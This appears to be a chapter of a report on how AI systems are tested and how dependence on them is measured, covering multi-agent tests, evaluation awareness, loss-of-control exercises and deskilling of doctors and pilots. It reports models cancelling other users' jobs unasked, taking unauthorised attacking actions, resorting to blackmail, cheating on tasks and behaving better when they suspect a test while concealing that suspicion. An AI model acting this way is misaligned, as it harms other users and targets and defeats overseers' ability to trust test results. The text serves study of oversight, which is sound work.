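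Each setting had its own problems. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Some models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Groups usually got more done when this happened, so scoring only the group's output would have rewarded this behavior.

In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed and still didn't act. Opus 5's teams failed to help some patients whose details arrived over several calls, and for 80% of those patients, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact. With clearer instructions, mainly to book urgent patients for the same day, the teams' success rate rose to 95%, well above the coordinator's.

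The group orders often failed because the agent placing the order checked out before a special request reached it, although someone had nearly always sent the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5's teams had failed, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

Staged tests are good at finding faults like these because researchers can change one thing and rerun the scenario, which is rarely possible after a real accident. But the episodes covered only a night or a morning, and the researchers controlled every agent. Agents that belong to strangers on the internet have no team lead, and nobody can give them all the same instructions.

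### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can lead a company to withhold a model. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

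In August, OpenAI had already expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did so after internal evaluations could not rule out that an upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By September OpenAI had also made it harder for staff to carry on after a warning, as they had done in June. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before any internal use of the model. Under such a rule, the model stays out of use until it passes, so managers don't have to recognise a warning and decide to stop.

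The company still sets the pass mark, and its competitors can choose a different one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work in August, days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. A test of a model can't include this commercial pressure, because it falls on the managers who read the results.

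### When a model suspects a test

A test helps predict a model's real behaviour only if the model behaves in much the same way outside it. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

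A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This is only a correlation, but experiments that changed models' awareness of being tested had similar results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of a test and decreased when they added it.

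The effect seems to differ between models. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line added to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If real use resembled the version without the line, a tester who saw only the version with it would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

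A model may also behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently concluded, without good reason, that its human targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that the situation was simulated is therefore a poor excuse for the attacks.

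In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, a gap that worries people less than the reverse. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for example, might continue past a warning that would stop it in ordinary work.

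This fits the Fable 5.2 result better than it first appears to, because the line added to that task revealed both that it was a test and that the test measured behaviour.

If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same kind of gap, it might have behaved better with customers than it did in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI would then have lost time and money by shelving it over a false alarm. Releasing a model that behaves well only in tests could do far more harm, some of it to people outside the company.

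Testers can't solve the problem just by reading what a model writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines activity inside its models. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

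Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how far to trust a model that passes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings so that they can detect or suppress its awareness of a test. The developer would have to grant that access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring of training and real use, simulated deployment, and audits that actively look for bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial situations, but it finds a failure only after the model has started work.

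More realistic tests can create new dangers, as AISI found when it gave agents access to the real internet. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. By October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and resumed most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions seem right, but cutting off the internet may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.

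Rare failures would be hard to find even if models never recognised tests. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million real tasks.

### Officials rehearse a loss of control

The people who decide what AI systems may do can practise too. RAND, which ran some of the early nuclear war games, now runs two-hour exercises about AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The fifty participants, about a third of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

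In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very hard. They also didn't know which machines the government could shut down, or what else would stop working if it did.

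The scenario concealed the attacker, so players predictably wanted to identify it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative. The break-in at Hugging Face later showed that tracing an agent can be difficult in practice.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the officials' own government had funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure, and the officials had no independent way to check its account of the risks. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally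 capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer control the danger through one company.

Both reports list what the players wanted, such as shutdown plans, secure communications and independent experts, but neither names a government decision that changed as a result. Britain's pandemic exercises produced similar lists, which officials only partly acted on.

RAND has an advantage over the organisers of Cold War games because it repeats its scenarios, which they seldom did. According to Girven, a member of RAND's team, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of the tools that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to trace an attack, to see whether they help. This could keep a government from buying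 a useless tool, if it acted on the results.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play competing governments and AI companies as the technology advances over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races to develop AI repeatedly made the situation less stable, players had trouble reconciling companies' interests with national ones, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The people who ran the games also reported these findings, and their expectations may have influenced both the play and what they noticed. The players also had no jobs, investors or elections to lose, so I expect real executives would find it harder to slow down.

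Writers decide what the AI does in these exercises, and researchers invent the people in the tests of models. Neither shows how a real manager and a real AI system would behave together after the system had been mostly right for months.

A shorter exercise from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, comes closer to an everyday decision about delegation. In this 60-minute role-play, described in Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave international consequences. The players must decide what to do about the tool before anyone fully understands the fault. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every organisation decide what to do with a system during that time before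 deploying it.

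## Gradual dependence on AI, which produces no incidents

An organisation can take a faulty AI system out of use only if somebody can still do its work. Removing the system gets harder the longer it works well, because people lose practice and employers stop training new staff to do the work.

Delegation to AI can therefore go irreversibly wrong either suddenly or gradually. A sudden failure often follows incidents that people can report. OpenAI's agents, for example, were leaving messages for one another on an internal server weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. In a gradual failure, people slowly lose skill, knowledge and the power to take decisions back, and each step looks like a success.

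Suppose an insurer lets an AI system settle small claims. Customers get their money sooner and complaints fall, so the insurer hands over large claims too. It stops hiring trainees because they would have no claims to practise on. Fifteen years later, the last employee who has assessed a claim by hand retires. No claim has gone badly wrong, but the insurer can no longer go back to human assessors if the system starts making mistakes or its supplier triples the price.

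Gradual loss of control can also end in a sudden failure. The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well both because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and thinking. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't ignore them for long.

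If AI does most of the work, institutions no longer depend on people for it, and voting and buying also lose some of their force. Institutions could then drift away from what people want without any AI system trying to seize power. Losses in one area would speed up losses in others, for example if companies that grew rich by using AI lobbied for laws that favoured more of it. People might keep a comfortable life but have a shrinking share of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure even their basic needs.

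The amount of delegation is a poor guide to this danger, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the right to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. A society that had handed over nearly everything would not be permanently disempowered if it could still take decisions back.

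In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objected that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and collect the profits, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He argued that power would end up with a small elite, which is bad but different from humanity as a whole losing it. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thought that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI was more competent than people and shared their aims.

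However, formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example also supports the sceptics, since English kings did not lose their power quietly; Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded.

Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse the trend. This is convincing for losses that people notice, such as jobs, but less so for a skill that nobody misses until they need it.

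Davidson's most practical objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. On this view, society will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help, so most of the work can wait. This argument is close to Wildavsky's case for trial and error and shares its weakness of assuming that people will see the trouble while they can still act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have ceded their authority. Whether Davidson is right to wait depends largely on whether anyone can measure the loss as it happens.

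### Why nobody files a report

Incident reports cover specific events, so they don't capture gradual dependence on AI. An employee who approves an AI system's recommendations slightly faster than last month has done nothing reportable, and neither has a company that leaves a vacancy unfilled. Even the broadest official definition of a near miss, in the federal guidance of October 2026, requires an event.

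People who gradually come to depend on AI are also badly placed to notice it. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually finds out, but someone whose attention or skill has faded doesn't know what they have missed. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each satisfactory result encourages people to rely on the system a little more, and serious failures may be too rare to correct them. Kasneci and Kasneci present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate how common it is. They mainly worry that failures like calibration debt weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise catch errors.

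A decline of this kind shows up only when somebody compares many decisions over time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the person who checks individual outputs, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from those who monitor how the whole system of people and AI performs over days or weeks. In many organisations, the manager who sees the overall figures looks at improvements in cost and speed.

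### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their unaided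 detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 patients they examined unaided after AI was introduced. None of those cases would have produced an incident report, because neither doctor nor patient would have known that anything was missed, and any cancer would appear years later. An individual doctor would probably not have noticed the drop either, since a fall from 28 patients with adenomas to 22 over 100 examinations could easily be due to chance.

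Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer growths. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone.

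One figure in the study supports this caution. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before AI was introduced, although trials usually show that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. Something other than lost skill may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI looks good in trials partly because doctors do worse when it is off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

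A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

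| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. If so, the Polish doctors had lost some vigilance, which they could recover, rather than skill. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in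 only one study, the Polish one.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airlines have had this problem for much longer. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Years of smooth automated flights had not shown how a crew would cope without the autopilot.

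In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues reported a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. A test of how smoothly they handled the controls would therefore not have shown that they had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

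The FAA told airlines in January 2013 that pilots were making more errors in manual flying, and encouraged them to let crews fly by hand when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued a rule requiring airlines, by 2019, to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly manually without reliable airspeed readings. But in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

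### Counting the tools that AI agents use

Governments can track how much work people are handing over before anyone loses a skill. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied 177,000 AI agent tools, software that lets an agent take actions such as searching a database or sending a payment. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) draws on that study to report that, in early 2026, half of the agents people had downloaded were meant to work in unconstrained environments. Most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many supported finance and business operations.

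Researchers could repeat such a count every few months to see, without waiting for an accident, whether delegation is spreading into new industries or moving from reading information to acting on it. But a download doesn't show whether anyone uses the tool, whether a person approves each action or whether that person could still do the job alone. Counts of public downloads also miss tools that companies build for themselves. The method measures how far delegation has spread, which is only the first step towards measuring dependence.

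### Overruling, checking and working without AI

Employers could learn more from their own records. The simplest indicator is how often staff overrule the AI, which most approval software could log automatically. The supplier could compare this rate across customers, and a regulator could require the figures for high-risk work. But a falling rate is ambiguous, as these invented figures for 1,000 decisions show.

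| | First year | Second year, better AI | Second year, weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors staff correct | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Good decisions staff wrongly overrule | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total overruled | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| AI errors that get through | 10 | 4 | 34 |

The overrule rate falls from 6% to 2.4% in both versions of the second year, but in one version more than three times as many errors get through as before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, likewise notes that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a sign of disempowerment.

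An employer can tell the two apart by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch. In airport security, software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The count is misleading if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if staff learn to recognise them, much as AI models learn to recognise tests.

Checking time is also easy to log, from when a recommendation appears to when someone approves it. A steady fall might mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that they have become quicker and the AI's explanations have improved. Staff who know about the timer can leave a case open while they do something else. Workload is harder to disguise, because an inspector could work it out from staffing records without relying on the timer. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 72 seconds for each.

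The most direct test of dependence is a timed drill in which staff do the work without AI. A hospital could switch its system off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and compare the results with those from before it adopted AI. An insurer could give its claims staff 50 old cases and measure their speed and accuracy. For essential services, outside inspectors could run the drills, as INPO's reviewers do when they watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Companies may not run drills voluntarily if competitors save money by skipping them, but a regulator or an insurer could require the results.

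A drill announced in advance mainly tests how well people prepare, and a short one can hide a shortage of staff. If a company has cut its claims department from 50 people to ten, all ten might pass even though the department could handle only a fifth of its former work. The drill should also test how much of the normal workload people could take over, for how long, and whether anyone has the authority to order them to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the power to do it.

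Results can also look reassuring because the staff learned the job before AI arrived. The Polish doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience. To detect a loss of skill between generations, employers would have to report newer staff's results separately and keep running the drills as older staff retire.
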